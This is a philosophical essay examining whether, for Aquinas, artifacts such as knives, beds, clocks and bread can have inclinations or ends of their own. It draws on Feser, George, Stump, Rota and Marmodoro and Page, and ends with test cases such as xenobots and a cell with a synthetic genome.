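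"Violence" seems a strong word for carpentry, since planks don't resist becoming a bed the way a stone resists being thrown upward. Oliver finds in Aristotle the more generous view that art can continue what nature has begun, sometimes by removing an obstacle. A doctor who sets a broken leg, for example, relies on the bone's own tendency to heal. Perhaps Aquinas means only that the maker's end is foreign to the material. That would be enough for his contrast with God, but it wouldn't be an objection to carpentry.

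He makes a similar point about ships in *The Principles of Natural Science*. Aristotle had said that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce a ship by nature. Aquinas comments that nature seems to differ from art only in being inside the thing rather than outside it. He then goes beyond Aristotle and says that nature is the divine art, impressed on things so that they move to a definite end. It is as if a shipbuilder could give timbers something by which they would move themselves into the form of a ship.

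In the Latin, God impresses the *ratio* of an art, which Barnes translates as its "design". An oak's plan is therefore in the oak itself, and no one has to fit the branches to the trunk. Barnes thinks Aquinas combines Aristotle's principle that natures work through inner sources toward definite ends with the principle that a thing without knowledge needs direction from outside. Aquinas reconciles the two by saying that God directs things through the inner sources he gives them. Human art imitates nature, which in turn imitates God's art.

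The historian Monte Johnson objects that medieval writers, and Aquinas in particular, turned final causes from a way of explaining nature into a way of proving that God exists. Barnes disagrees. He reads Aquinas as explaining an ordinary natural process by the natures involved in it, and turning to God to explain nature as a whole. Barnes adds that Aquinas mentions providence only once in his commentary on the *Physics*, so Aquinas evidently thought he could say a good deal about nature without it.

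Aquinas writes as if no shipbuilder could ever give timbers the power to move themselves toward the form of a ship, but he doesn't say there what prevents it. If someone managed it, the source of that motion would be inside the timbers, which is all that separates nature from art in this passage. It would still be hard to see how being a ship would be good for the timbers.

Aquinas's two accounts also differ. In the *Disputed Questions*, an inclination is natural if it follows from a form that the thing's director gave it. In the *Summa*, the director must give the thing its nature, not add something to a nature it already has. The two accounts agree about arrows and stones, but not about a steel needle that someone has stroked with a magnet. The person who strokes the needle gives it a lasting condition, and it then swings north without being pushed. The needle seems like the stone under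 the first account but more like the arrow under the second, because it was already steel. Aquinas might say that steel has a natural readiness to become magnetic, and that the person only makes use of it. Whether training a machine is more like shooting an arrow or making a stone heavy may depend on which account we apply.

Aquinas doesn't regard every added form as violent. He thinks that the final end of human beings is to see God, and that human nature can't reach this end by its own powers. As Oliver explains, Aquinas therefore says that God adds a supernatural form to human nature, so that a person moves toward the vision of God and isn't just carried there. The person already has a nature when God adds this form, yet the resulting motion is the person's own. So a human maker's contribution can't be violent merely because it adds something to an existing nature. Aquinas could say that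 only the author of a nature can add to it in this way, but he would need a reason for that, and he doesn't give one in the remark in the *Summa*.

### Is nature then an artifact of God?

If nature is God's art, oaks and dogs seem to be God's artifacts. William Paley, an English clergyman, argued similarly in *Natural Theology* (1802). We infer that somebody designed a watch because its parts work together for a purpose, and Paley thought we should infer the same about the parts of living things. One of his examples is the lens of a fish's eye, which is much rounder than a land animal's because it has to focus light that arrives through water. Paley asked what more a maker of optical instruments could have done to show his knowledge.

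Feser thinks Paley and Aquinas have very different ideas of nature. On his reading, Paley treats a living thing as if it were Tarzan's hammock. Feser accepts that God designed natural things, if this means only that the divine intellect is the ultimate cause of their natures. But he says the immediate source of a thing's ends is its substantial form. We can learn that copper conducts electricity by studying copper, whether or not we believe in God. We need a separate argument to show that such tendencies depend on God.

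Feser (2010), in *Intelligent design theory and mechanism*, brings the same charge against the modern intelligent design movement. He quotes a defender who argues that the art of building life is no more in the physical stuff of living things than the art of making statues is in stone. Aristotle imagined the art inside the wood to show what nature is like, whereas this defender keeps the art outside, so that living things get their organisation as statues do.

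In *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Edward Feser’s “Teleology”* (2010) and *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley’s Argument From Design* (2015), the Thomist philosopher Marie George rejects Feser's contrast. The dispute is about the Fifth Way, the last of five arguments for God's existence that Aquinas gives near the start of the *Summa*. Aquinas argues that natural bodies without knowledge regularly act so as to obtain what is best, so they reach their ends by tendency and not by chance. But a thing without knowledge tends to an end only if something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things.

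George writes Aquinas's argument out as two syllogisms and finds no mention of intrinsic ends in the premises. One premise is about things that work regularly and get good results, and she points out that this covers artifacts such as washing machines as well. Aquinas's illustration is an arrow, and George counts at least a dozen places where he uses it to make this point. Paley concludes only that an intelligent being ordered the parts of the eye, which leaves open whether God imposed the order from outside or gave it to the eye from within. George therefore thinks the two arguments are compatible and very similar.

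In *Thomism versus design argument*, Feser (2011) answers an article by George by saying that no one denies that Aquinas and Paley both argue for an intelligent cause. Feser objects to how Paley argues for that cause, and to an idea of God's intelligence that makes it too much like ours.

George seems to be right about the wording of the Fifth Way. Weigel says that the arrow can mislead readers, because Aquinas holds elsewhere that a thing's tendencies come from its form. But the fact that Aquinas believed this doesn't show that his premises require it. George accepts that the difference between what God impresses and what people impress matters for understanding how God governs the world. She denies only that it plays any part in this proof. So she could agree with Feser about the oak and the bed while disagreeing with him about Paley.

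The theologian Simon Gaine, a Dominican like Aquinas, raises a different objection in reply to a paper by Feser on computation in nature. In *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, Feser (2017) says he argued in that paper that ideas such as information and software apply to the natural world only if an Aristotelian philosophy of nature is correct. He also concluded there that natural objects are not a kind of artifact, and hence that God does not relate to them as an artificer.

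Gaine, in *God is an Artificer*, answers that Aquinas never denied that God is an artificer, and often said so. In one place he calls natural things "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself." A craftsman works by thought and choice, so comparing God to a craftsman helped Aquinas argue that God created the world freely and not by necessity. He also used the comparison to explain why God's Word, through which God made the world, should be the one to restore it, since a craftsman repairs a damaged work according to the design he made it from.

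Gaine doesn't think this commits anyone to Paley's argument. Unlike a human maker, God needs no material to work on. A man can use an axe to cut without having given it its form, whereas God gives things their forms and keeps them in existence. God's art can therefore produce substantial forms and intrinsic ends, so a tree can be God's artifact without being like a watch.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "artifact". Feser defines an artifact as something with an accidental form and an end imposed from outside, so no tree can be one. Gaine uses the word for whatever a maker produces by skill, so a tree can be one. They agree that the tree has a form of its own and that God gave it that form. But Gaine's usage makes it easier to see that having a maker can't be what deprives a thing of ends of its own, since on Aquinas's account every oak has a maker. If a bed has no ends of its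 own, the reason must lie in what a carpenter can do with wood.

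## Why does Aquinas say artifacts have inclinations only through their materials?

If a thing can have a maker and still have ends of its own, Aquinas needs another reason for saying that a knife or a bed has none. He finds it in the form that the maker gives the material. He holds that a thing's natural appetite follows from its form, so he has to explain why no appetite follows from the form of a knife.

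### The falling knife

In *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas uses a falling knife as an example of an artifact that moves only through its material. The knife falls because it is iron, and the same iron would have fallen if the smith had made it into a hinge.

Aquinas says in the Latin text of *What Is Nature?*, the lecture that contains the example, that artificial things "happen" to be iron or stone. The smith could have used bronze, so it is a coincidence that this knife is iron.

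A knife's fall doesn't prove much on its own. A dog doesn't fall because it is a dog either, yet Aquinas thinks it has many inclinations as a dog. He has to show that a knife doesn't tend to do anything as a knife.

Aquinas's claim that materials have no natural potential for the forms that art gives them partly explains his view. For him, a change can be natural even when its cause is outside the thing that changes. He thought that a separate being moves the heavenly bodies, but he still called their motion natural because they have a natural potential for it. However, the claim about materials concerns only how a knife comes to be. Iron might have no inclination toward a certain form and still behave in a new way once it had that form.

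Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul* suggests that he thought an artifact's form adds little. Aristotle imagines an axe that is a natural body. Being an axe would be its soul, and if it lost that, it would be an axe only in name. Aristotle continues, "But as it is, it is an axe." Aquinas takes him to mean that a real axe is still in a sense an axe after it loses its form, because the substance of an artificial body is its matter, and the iron remains.

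Sirridge (1997), in *As It Is, It Is an Ax*, argues that Aquinas misread a simple remark by Aristotle. According to Sirridge, Aristotle was only returning from his imaginary axe to real ones, which have no souls, and he would hardly have called what remains an axe if he had meant the iron. Sirridge seems to be right about Aristotle, but the misreading is good evidence of what Aquinas believed. If iron is the only substance in an axe, the axe's inclinations must be those of iron, unless the smith's work gave it others.

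### Why a talisman has no power of its own

In his writings against magic, Aquinas explains what a craftsman's work can and can't add to his materials. Some people claimed that an image made under the right constellation took a power from the stars and could produce remarkable effects. Medieval physics attributed the hidden powers of natural bodies, such as a magnet's power to attract iron, to the influence of the heavens. These people argued that artificial bodies are under the same heavens and so might acquire hidden powers too.

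Aquinas replies in *Question 96. Superstition in observances* of the *Summa* that a natural body's powers result from its substantial form. An artificial form comes from an idea in the craftsman's mind and is nothing but composition, order and shape. A bed's form is mainly composition, because a carpenter joins the parts, and a statue's form is shape. Aquinas concludes that artificial forms "cannot have a natural active force." An image receives whatever it does from the heavens because it is gold or stone, so an unworked lump of the same gold would have it too.

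This reply assumes that natural powers come from substantial forms. Aquinas argues for that in *De operationibus occultis naturae* (1939 translation), a letter to a knight who had asked him about hidden powers. A stone falls because earth is its dominant element, but none of the elements explains why a magnet attracts iron or why rhubarb purges the body. Perhaps some higher agent merely uses the magnet, as the moon moves the sea.

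Aquinas gives two reasons for denying that a higher agent merely uses the magnet to attract iron or the rhubarb to purge. First, when a higher agent merely uses a thing, other things of the same kind often lack the effect. Not all water has tides, and not every dead man's bones heal the sick, but every magnet attracts iron. Second, such an effect occurs only while the agent is using the thing. A saw cuts wood only when a carpenter moves it, but rhubarb purges whenever a patient takes it. Aquinas concludes that the power is permanently in the magnet or the rhubarb. Since every member of the kind has it, he reasons, it must come from what makes them members of that kind, which is their form in the appropriate matter.

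He adds that powers which go beyond a thing's nature don't last. Hot water heats other things, but only for a while. (The magnetised needle is awkward for him here too, since it can keep its power for years.)

An artificial form is an accident of the material and doesn't give it a new nature, so Aquinas thinks it can't be the source of a lasting power such as killing snakes on sight. If snakes died when they saw a carving, some spirit would have to be using the carving as a carpenter uses a saw. He says the same about magic words. The sounds are natural, but their meaning comes from the speaker's mind, and a meaning can't change a body by natural means.

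In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, Aquinas argues that shape is not a source of action. If it were, mathematical bodies would act, but a cube in geometry doesn't do anything. He also says that shape can't make matter readier to receive an influence, because we can define a shape without mentioning any physical material.

This argument is weak because shape is not the only form that does nothing apart from matter. Aquinas himself says in his commentary on the *Physics* that the composite of form and matter acts, not the form. A hot stove warms the room, for example, but heat could not warm anything without a stove or some other hot thing. We still need to know whether a piece of iron with an edge can do something because of the edge.

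The claim about readiness is also false as it stands. A kilogram of iron rolled into a sheet one millimetre thick has about twenty times the surface area of a kilogram cast as a ball, so the sheet heats much faster in a fire.

Aquinas has a better argument about statues. Augustine reports that Hermes, a legendary Egyptian sage, spoke of statues with sense and spirit that foresaw the future and made people ill or well. Aquinas answers that a living thing's source of life is its substantial form, and that nothing can receive a new substantial form without losing the one it had. A sculptor who makes a copper statue changes only the shape. The copper is still copper, so the statue has not become alive. Aquinas adds that self-movement of this kind requires at least the sense of touch, which requires an organ with a balance of hot and cold, wet and dry. Stone, wax and metal lack that balance.

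Much of this argument depends on Aquinas's view that a thing has only one substantial form at a time, but we can at least check that the copper survives. The argument shows that nobody makes a living thing just by shaping metal. It doesn't cover cases in which a maker's work destroys the old substance, as a cook's fire does.

Aquinas also mentions a reply that he doesn't fully answer. An artifact's shape is rather like the form of a species, since it makes the thing a statue and not a bowl. Perhaps, then, an image could get a power from the stars "not as a figure", but because the figure makes it the kind of artifact it is. He says only that this wouldn't apply to the letters and symbols that magicians inscribe, which can only be signs addressed to some intelligent being.

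Marsilio Ficino, a Florentine philosopher and priest, used a similar idea in a medical book of 1489. *Naturam Ars Imitatur* (Beiweis 2018) draws on the historian Brian Copenhaver, who found that Ficino treated figures as accidents that resemble substances. This let Ficino say that talismans worked naturally, without demons. Ficino was not a Thomist, and a resemblance to substantial forms is hardly enough to give a carving the powers of those forms, but Aquinas had not entirely ruled out the suggestion.

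Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, explain the contrast differently. They observe that Aquinas never gives an explicit account of what separates artifacts from substances. On their reading, the artisan's contribution means that the form of a product is not fully responsible for what the product is, so the product has only an accidental unity. This would give Aquinas a reason that does not depend on the weakness of shape, because if a bed is not strictly one thing, no single thing exists to have its own inclination.

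### How a saw acts

Aquinas explains how tools such as knives and saws act by distinguishing two actions of an instrument. In the third part of the *Summa*, where he asks whether sacraments cause grace, he says that an axe cuts because it is sharp and makes a bed because it is an instrument of the carpenter's art. Cutting is the axe's own action, but it shares in making a bed only because a carpenter uses it. The two actions happen together, since the axe helps to make the bed by cutting.

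Aquinas thinks the same thing happens inside living bodies. Heat on its own only heats, but the natural heat of a plant or animal acts as an instrument of its soul and turns food into flesh.

In his letter on hidden powers, Aquinas seems to give the tool a smaller role. He says that sawing is mainly the carpenter's action and only secondarily the saw's, and that it doesn't follow from any form that stays in the saw after the carpenter has finished. Since the teeth do stay in the saw, he probably means that they don't make it saw anything when nobody is moving it. This agrees with his account of the axe, whose edge makes it fit to cut once the carpenter supplies the motion.

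A sharp knife comes close to passing the tests that Aquinas applied to rhubarb. Every sharp knife cuts bread when somebody presses it against a loaf. The knife does need a user, but rhubarb also purges only when somebody takes it. Aquinas could answer that rhubarb keeps working after the patient swallows it, while a knife stops cutting when the hand stops. A falling blade is a harder case because nobody has to push it, but the weight of its iron moves it in place of a hand.

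Aquinas doesn't regard use as an injury to the instrument. He says an instrument's matter and form ought to suit what the user intends, so being moved by the user fits its nature as an instrument very well. This is milder than his remark that what people impress on natural things involves violence. We can reconcile the two by saying that being swung is foreign to an axe as iron but not as an axe. This also means that axes, as a kind, have a standard by which splitting logs suits them and hammering rocks doesn't. But that standard comes from what woodcutters need, and a blunt axe has no tendency to get sharp again.

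### What a clock does

A clock is a better test than an axe, because it works without anyone holding it. Aquinas mentions clocks in the *Summa Theologica*, when he asks whether animals make choices. An objector describes a hound that has followed a stag to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that anything moved by reason shows the order of that reason, even if it has no reason itself. Arrows in flight, clocks, and other machines all show this kind of order. The order in the hound comes from God's art, so its behavior doesn't prove that it reasons.

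The clocks Aquinas had in mind were probably driven by water. In 1271, at about the time he wrote this part of the *Summa*, the English astronomer Robertus Anglicus reported that clockmakers were trying to build a wheel that would turn exactly once a day but had not yet succeeded. The weight-driven clock came into use soon afterwards. It fits Aquinas's account just as well, since it runs on falling lead instead of falling water.

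The lead hangs from a cord wound round a drum. As it descends, it turns the drum, which turns a train of toothed wheels and finally the hand. With nothing to slow it, the lead would drop to the floor in a few seconds, so the maker adds an escapement, a catch that stops the last wheel and releases it one tooth at a time. In later clocks a pendulum works the catch. The lead then comes down in tiny, equal steps over a day or a week.

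Nearly all of the clock's motion comes from the heaviness of its lead weight, so the motion belongs to the clock as falling belongs to the knife, through its material. The lead would pull on its cord even without the wheels. The materials also contribute stiffness, since wheels of soft wax would bend. The maker contributes the order. For example, a wheel with twelve times as many teeth as the small wheel that drives it turns once for every twelve turns of the small wheel, which keeps an hour hand in step with a minute hand.

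The timing is less easy to assign. For small swings, a pendulum's period is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum just under a metre long takes two seconds to swing across and back. The weight of the bob doesn't appear in the formula, so a lead bob and a brass one keep the same time. Lengthening the pendulum by one millimetre makes the clock lose about 43 seconds a day. Without heaviness the pendulum wouldn't swing at all, but its rate depends on a length that the clockmaker chose.

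The clock as a clock contributes mainly this ordering of motions that started elsewhere, and the ordering isn't a tendency to tell the time. When the lead reaches the floor, it has gone as far as it can toward where it tends. The clock then stops, and nothing in it tends to lift the lead again. If somebody sets the hands four minutes fast, the clock keeps that error as steadily as it would have kept the right time. The people who need to know the hour have to wind it and correct it.

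Some clocks also counteract a disturbance without anyone's help. In the eighteenth century, the English clockmaker John Harrison wanted a timekeeper that would not speed up or slow down at sea as the temperature changed, so he fastened a strip of brass to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel when warmed, which makes the joined strips bend, and this bending adjusts the spring that controls the clock's rate. Aquinas could reply that each metal only expands, as it would anywhere else. But neither strip would bend if warmed evenly on its own. They bend because of how Harrison put them together, so in this case composition seems to contribute something that the separate metals do not.

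### Does shape do nothing?

Aquinas noticed that a knife falls because of its iron, not its shape, since an iron hinge would fall too. But the same reasoning can be used against him when applied to cutting. Blades of iron, bronze and volcanic glass all cut, and an iron ball doesn't. The material has to be hard, but among hard materials the edge makes the difference, so a knife seems to cut because it is a knife rather than because of its iron.

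Pressure is force divided by area, so the same push through an edge a thousandth as wide produces a thousand times the pressure. The hand supplies the force, and the iron holds its shape while the bread gives way. The iron's shape determines how concentrated the force is, and so whether the loaf is cut or just squashed.

There is an even more direct counterpart to the falling knife. A hollow steel ball twenty centimetres across, with a wall one millimetre thick, weighs about one kilogram and displaces about four kilograms of water. If someone pushes it under and lets go, it rises. Solid steel sinks. Aquinas might say that the ball rises because of the air in it, since air was supposed to rise through water by nature. But if we pump the air out, the ball rises slightly more readily, although there is no material left in it except steel. (Aquinas followed Aristotle in thinking that nature contains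 no empty space, so he would have rejected the experiment.)

Not all later Thomists held that shape contributes nothing. Historians of Renaissance magic credit Tommaso de Vio (1469–1534), a Dominican cardinal known as Cajetan who wrote a commentary on the *Summa*, with the view that shape alone is not the source of a natural action but can be a joint source with the natural qualities of the body that has it. Aristotle had said something similar in *On the Heavens*, where he denies that shape makes a body move up or down but allows that it makes the body move faster or slower. The hollow ball suggests that shape can do more than Aristotle allows.

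The concession doesn't show that talismans work. Shape affects what a body does in ways we can follow, through pressure, surface or buoyancy. Engraving a lion on a gold ring barely changes these, and certainly not in a way that would cure a kidney, so anyone who thinks the engraving heals still has to explain how.

If Cajetan is right, Aquinas can't say that an artificial form makes no difference to what a thing does, but he can still say that such a form never starts an action. In these examples, the cook's arm, the weight of the lead and the push of the water supply the action, and the shape determines the result. This account seems adequate for the knife, which doesn't tend to cut anything while it lies in a drawer.

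A defender of the knife could reply that Feser counts the phosphorus in a match head as directed toward flame, even though somebody has to strike the match. In that loose sense, a sharp knife seems just as directed toward cutting. The ball doesn't even need striking. It presses upward when held under water, which solid steel would not do. So "only through its materials" has to mean "through its materials as somebody has arranged them", which is a much weaker claim than Aquinas made.

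A Thomist can answer with Feser's test for substantial form. We can calculate that the ball will rise from the weight of the steel, the size of the hollow and the weight of the water, so we need no further form to explain its rising. The same goes for the knife and Harrison's strip. On this answer, an artifact can have new tendencies, but they always result from combining tendencies that its parts and surroundings already had.

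This position is reasonable, but it makes the case against artifacts having inclinations of their own depend on a claim about natural things, that the powers of an oak or of phosphorus are more than the combined effects of their parts. If Thomists could rely on Aquinas's view that shape does nothing, they would not have to argue for that claim here.

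## Can anything made by art be a substance with ends of its own?

Aquinas says that bread has a substantial form, even though a baker makes it by skill and for a purpose, just as a smith makes a knife. He says the same of the frogs and snakes that he thought people could produce by art. Yet he treats a knife as existing material in a new arrangement, and scholars still disagree about how his view of bread and these animals fits with what he says about knives and beds. Davenport (2025), in *Aquinas on Artifacts and Artificial Forms*, finds "little clarity or consensus" on how Aquinas understood the things people make.

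### Bread, frogs and serpents

Catholics believe that when a priest consecrates bread at Mass, the whole substance of the bread becomes the body of Christ, while its accidents, such as its colour and taste, stay the same. Because of this belief, Aquinas had to decide what kind of form bread has. In *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament*, an article in the third part of the *Summa*, an opponent argues that bread is artificial, so its form is an accident, and that since the accidents remain after the consecration, the form must remain too. Aquinas thinks this can't be right, because if the form stayed, only the bread's matter would change, and only into the matter of Christ's body, whereas the priest says "This is My body."

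Aquinas replies that art can make a thing with a substantial form, though only by using the powers of nature. The baker mixes the flour and water, but the heat of the fire turns the mixture into bread.

His other example is frogs and serpents, which Marmodoro and Page take to be the work of magicians. Aquinas believed that some animals arise from rotting matter without parents. In a passage quoted in *Aristotelian-Thomistic Contribution to the Contemporary Studies on Biological Life and Its Origin* (2023), he says that the power of the heavenly bodies, acting on suitable matter, is enough to produce such animals, whereas a man can come only from a man. So a magician would only have to bring the right materials together for natural powers to produce a frog, rather than shape it as a sculptor shapes a statue. The example shows what Aquinas's principles allow, even though nobody now thinks that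 frogs can arise in this way.

Aquinas probably had reasons beyond rescuing the doctrine of the Eucharist for giving bread a substantial form. In his early commentary on the theology textbook known as the *Sentences*, he had already said that art can bring about a substantial form, and his example has nothing to do with the Mass. In the passage, which Salles (2011) quotes in *A biologia sintética e as categorias da metafísica clássica*, Aquinas says that a person who sets wood alight uses art to bring about the form of fire, which he regarded as a substance. He adds that people can never bring about certain other substantial forms by art, because they can't find the active and passive powers those forms require. They can only make something similar.

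If bread has a substantial form, it should do something because of that form. Aquinas accepts this when another opponent points out that consecrated bread still nourishes people. He says some of what bread does follows from its substantial form, and he quotes a psalm in which bread strengthens the human heart. After the consecration, God miraculously gives this power to the accidents. So ordinary bread feeds people because it is bread, even though a baker made it for that purpose. If nourishing people is an intrinsic end of bread, it isn't directed toward the bread's own good.

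Bread may not be the best example of a new substance. Baking makes the starch in flour swell and the gluten set, but most of the starch is still starch. Aquinas thought that only the powers of the ingredients survive in a true mixture, but a modern chemist would say that several of the ingredients themselves are still present in bread.

### Stump's test: powers that the parts lack

In *Aquinas* (2003), the philosopher Eleonore Stump proposes much the same test that Feser applies to vines. A substance has powers that aren't simply the sum of those its parts have outside the whole. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, but water puts fires out. An axe seems to have few powers besides the hardness and weight of its iron and wood. Rooney (2023) notes that Stump uses the modern idea of emergence in an unusual way, because on her reading of Aquinas new substances can emerge as well as new properties.

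Stump finds styrofoam hard to classify. Chemists make it by linking molecules of styrene, an oily liquid, into long chains and then filling the plastic with gas. People designed it, so it looks like an artifact, but Stump admits that it seems closer to water than to axes because it behaves so differently from its ingredients. Salles quotes her remark that modern technology would have made it much harder for Aquinas to separate substances from artifacts. The historian of philosophy Robert Pasnau goes further and suggests that only the state of thirteenth-century technology kept artifacts from being substances.

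Styrofoam is a problem only if nothing people make can be a substance, and Aquinas's remark about bread rules out that assumption. Marmodoro and Page have a better objection. By Stump's test, a computer would be a substance, because it can do things that none of its components can do alone. So would devices closer to Aquinas's time, such as a compass or an astrolabe (an instrument for finding the positions of the stars). Marmodoro and Page think Aquinas would have classed all of these as artifacts.

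Stump could make the test stricter by requiring powers that we couldn't work out even from the parts and their arrangement. That would exclude the computer, because engineers can work out what it will do from its circuits. But chemists can now calculate many properties of water from its electrons and nuclei, so the stricter test might exclude water too. A Thomist might answer that the calculation starts from electrons as they behave in water, not in separate atoms of hydrogen and oxygen. A transistor stays the same when we take it out of a computer, whereas hydrogen in water no longer has the electron structure of a free hydrogen atom. This seems a real difference, but Stump's test doesn't mention what happens to the parts.

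### Rota and Brower: art that works through nature

Rota (2004) argues that, for Aquinas, some artifacts are substances in virtue of their form. Scholars often attribute to Aquinas the claim that no artifact is, but Rota argues that this oversimplifies his view, drawing on three passages they had overlooked. Art can't produce a substantial form by its own power, but it can do so by directing natural powers, as the baker does with fire.

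This reading explains why Aquinas sometimes sounds much stricter. When he calls all artificial forms accidental, he presumably means the forms that art produces by its own power, such as the shape of a statue. The reading also resolves the puzzle of styrofoam, because chemists choose the ingredients and the temperature, but the molecules link up by their own powers.

Jeffrey Brower, another interpreter of Aquinas, accepts Rota's reading. He suggests that when Aquinas contrasts artificial things with natural ones, Aquinas may only be distinguishing what people produce from what nature produces, not dividing the world into two kinds of being. On this view, "artifact" describes a thing's history and "substance" describes what it is, so a loaf can be both, just as a woman can be both an immigrant and a dentist.

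The main difficulty is that every craft uses natural powers. A joiner relies on glue to set, and a smith on fire to soften iron. Rota can say that the smith makes no new substance, because the product is still iron when it cools. But then he needs a test for when a new substance has come about, and it can't be the use of natural powers, since the smith uses them too. Marmodoro and Page report that Rota, like Stump, treats new powers as the mark of a substantial form. If so, the computer is a problem for him as well.

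A clay pot shows how closely the two kinds of making can be combined. The heat of the kiln turns the clay into ceramic, which water can no longer soften, while the potter's hands give the pot its shape. On Rota's account, the potter may have used the power of fire to produce a new substance, the ceramic, but the pot as a pot would still have only an accidental form.

One passage in Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics* fits Brower's gloss badly. Aquinas says there that artificial things are an especially clear case of things that are not substances. He adds that genuine substances are natural in their being and have also come to be by natural means. If he meant both conditions strictly, whether a thing is a genuine substance would depend partly on how it came to be. Salles reads the passage less strictly, as denying only that artifacts are substances through the forms that art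 gives them.

### Feser's test: parts that work together by themselves

Feser also distinguishes vines from hammocks by their ends, which are intrinsic only in the vine. Vincent Torley, a defender of intelligent design, had argued that an artifact can have built-in ends, since corn has them and people bred corn from a wild grass called teosinte. Feser (2011), in *Reply to Torley and Cudworth*, answers that corn isn't an artifact. An artifact's parts have no tendency of their own to function together as that whole. The roots and leaves of a vine have such a tendency, but the vines in Tarzan's hammock don't. The farmers who bred corn drew out tendencies already in teosinte, just as the people who bred dogs drew out tendencies already in wolves.

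Feser points out that human babies are in a sense man-made too. In *Welcome to the machine* (2014), he calls human involvement "a secondary issue" and also counts water synthesised in a laboratory among man-made things with substantial forms. He thinks plastic, glass and styrofoam plausibly have them too. A plastic cup would then be like the clay pot, a natural material with an imposed shape. Conversely, a pile formed by stones rolling down a hill has no maker, but it has only an accidental form.

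Marmodoro and Page object that Feser's account doesn't settle the case of the magicians' frogs. They find it unclear whether the frogs' tendencies are intrinsic or imposed by the magicians' use of them. They were responding to a 2013 article, and Feser's other writings seem to supply an answer. If a frog keeps catching flies after the magician leaves, catching flies is one of the frog's own ends. The magician may also use the frog to impress a king, but that is a further end, like the one Tarzan gives the vines.

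Corn is a harder case for Feser than he suggests. Its kernels stay on the cob inside a tight husk, so the plant can hardly spread its seed unless someone picks and sows it. Corn therefore depends on people year after year, much as the hammock depends on Tarzan. Feser could reply that each plant grows and ripens by itself once sown, and that people only help it to reproduce. This is probably right, but then a need for regular human help doesn't always show that an end is extrinsic.

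The test is also difficult to apply to uniform materials. A vine's roots and leaves work together, but it is hard to say which parts of a lump of plastic do, or for what purpose. Feser instead argues that plastic has a substantial form because it has irreducible causal powers, so he faces the same objection about computers that Stump does.

### Marmodoro and Page's test: one form throughout

Marmodoro and Page think new powers can't be what makes something a substance, because artificial forms can bring new powers too. A sundial, for example, tells the time, which no piece of stone or metal does alone. They look at what a form does to the parts. The form of a saw doesn't make its iron hard. The smith chooses iron because it is already hard, and he has to accept that it will rust. A cat turns milk and fish into cat flesh and bone, so what each part of it is depends on the cat's form. Marmodoro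 and Page say that a substantial form "descends" into the whole body.

Aquinas held that a form added to something already complete, as a table's shape is added to wood, is only an accident. By this test, a society isn't a substance, because its members are already substances. A computer isn't one either, whatever it can do, because its silicon and copper would still be silicon and copper outside it.

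Bread passes part of the test, because every bit of bread is bread and so its form extends throughout it. But Marmodoro and Page also require a thing's form to be responsible for its coming to be, and a loaf comes to be because a baker puts flour and water in an oven. They therefore call bread a "deficient" substance. In a footnote, they say the magicians' frogs and snakes also lack forms that generate themselves, although every bit of a living frog is a frog.

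The requirement about coming to be is the weak point of this account. Suppose two frogs are alike in every organ and habit, but one hatched from an egg and a magician made the other. It is hard to see what the second frog lacks now. Stones raise a similar problem. When lava cools into basalt, the form of basalt doesn't bring the rock into being, just as the form of bread doesn't produce a loaf, yet Aquinas counts stones as natural bodies. Marmodoro and Page could answer that no artisan takes part when lava cools, but we would still need to know why an artisan's part in making bread affects what the bread is.

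### Frog cells that surgeons put together

In *Living robots*, Coghlan and Leins describe xenobots, which are less than a millimetre across and consist of 500 to 1,000 cells from frog embryos. The cells are naturally sticky, and researchers use microsurgery to join them into a chosen shape. One of the researchers called the result both "a new class of artefact" and a living organism.

Thomists have written little about xenobots. In *Xenobots and living machines*, tacf (2023), an anonymous member of a Catholic internet forum, argues that a xenobot is a machine with living tissue as its material. Muscle cells can already contract, so a clump of them that crawls across a dish is only using this power in new surroundings. The writer imagines a man who ties two cows' tails together with string to make a better fan. The man has put living things to a new use, but he hasn't created a new kind of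 animal.

The cow example fits Marmodoro and Page's test well. The cells in a xenobot were skin or muscle before the surgery and still are afterwards, so no single form seems to make them what they are. A xenobot might pass Stump's test, since it can push loose particles into heaps, which a single cell can't do. On Rota's account it matters that the cells stick together by their own power, but this doesn't show that they have become one substance.

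Feser's test gives the least certain result. The researchers chose the shape, which makes the xenobot seem like a hammock, but its cells hold together without anyone retying them, unlike a hammock's vines. In a later version, reported in 2021, frog skin cells gathered into balls without being sculpted and swam by beating tiny hairs. If cells do this by themselves, it is harder to say that the researchers imposed the arrangement. Still, the clumps live only on the food stored in their cells and die when it runs out. It seems safest to say that the cells have ends of their own and to leave open whether the whole xenobot does.

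### A cell with a manufactured genome

A bacterium made with a synthetic genome is a clearer case. INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science, describes how a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute produced one in 2010. They synthesised the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has 1.08 million base pairs of DNA, and put it into a cell of a related species. Kaebnick (2010), in *Is the Synthetic Cell about Life?*, notes that the receiving cell's original genome was gone. The cell survived and multiplied under the new genome's control.

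This cell is a substance by Stump's test, because it feeds, grows and divides, and none of its molecules does any of these things alone. It also passes Feser's test, because its membrane, enzymes and DNA work together without anyone arranging them from day to day.

Salles applies Rota's account to the cell. The team's skill produced the arrangement of the genome by its own power, and that arrangement is an artificial form. The cell's substantial form came about through natural powers that the team set to work. Salles concludes that the cell is both an artifact and a substance, so Aquinas wouldn't have to revise his principles.

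Salles also considers whether the team changed only an accidental feature of a cell that was already alive. He sets this aside partly because it doesn't fit the way scientists describe their work, but that is a weak reason, since the institute naturally wanted to present its result as new life. The receiving cell supplied the membrane and all the machinery for reading DNA, which somewhat favours the view that the change was accidental. If that view is correct, the cell was a living substance before the experiment and remained one, so it has ends of its own, just as a new living substance would.

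Marmodoro and Page's test gives an odd result. The cell makes its own parts out of what it absorbs, so its form extends throughout it as they require. But people intervened in producing the first such cell, which presumably makes it "deficient", like bread. Its descendants came from ordinary cell division, so we would have to call them genuine substances and the first cell a deficient one, even if nobody could tell them apart.

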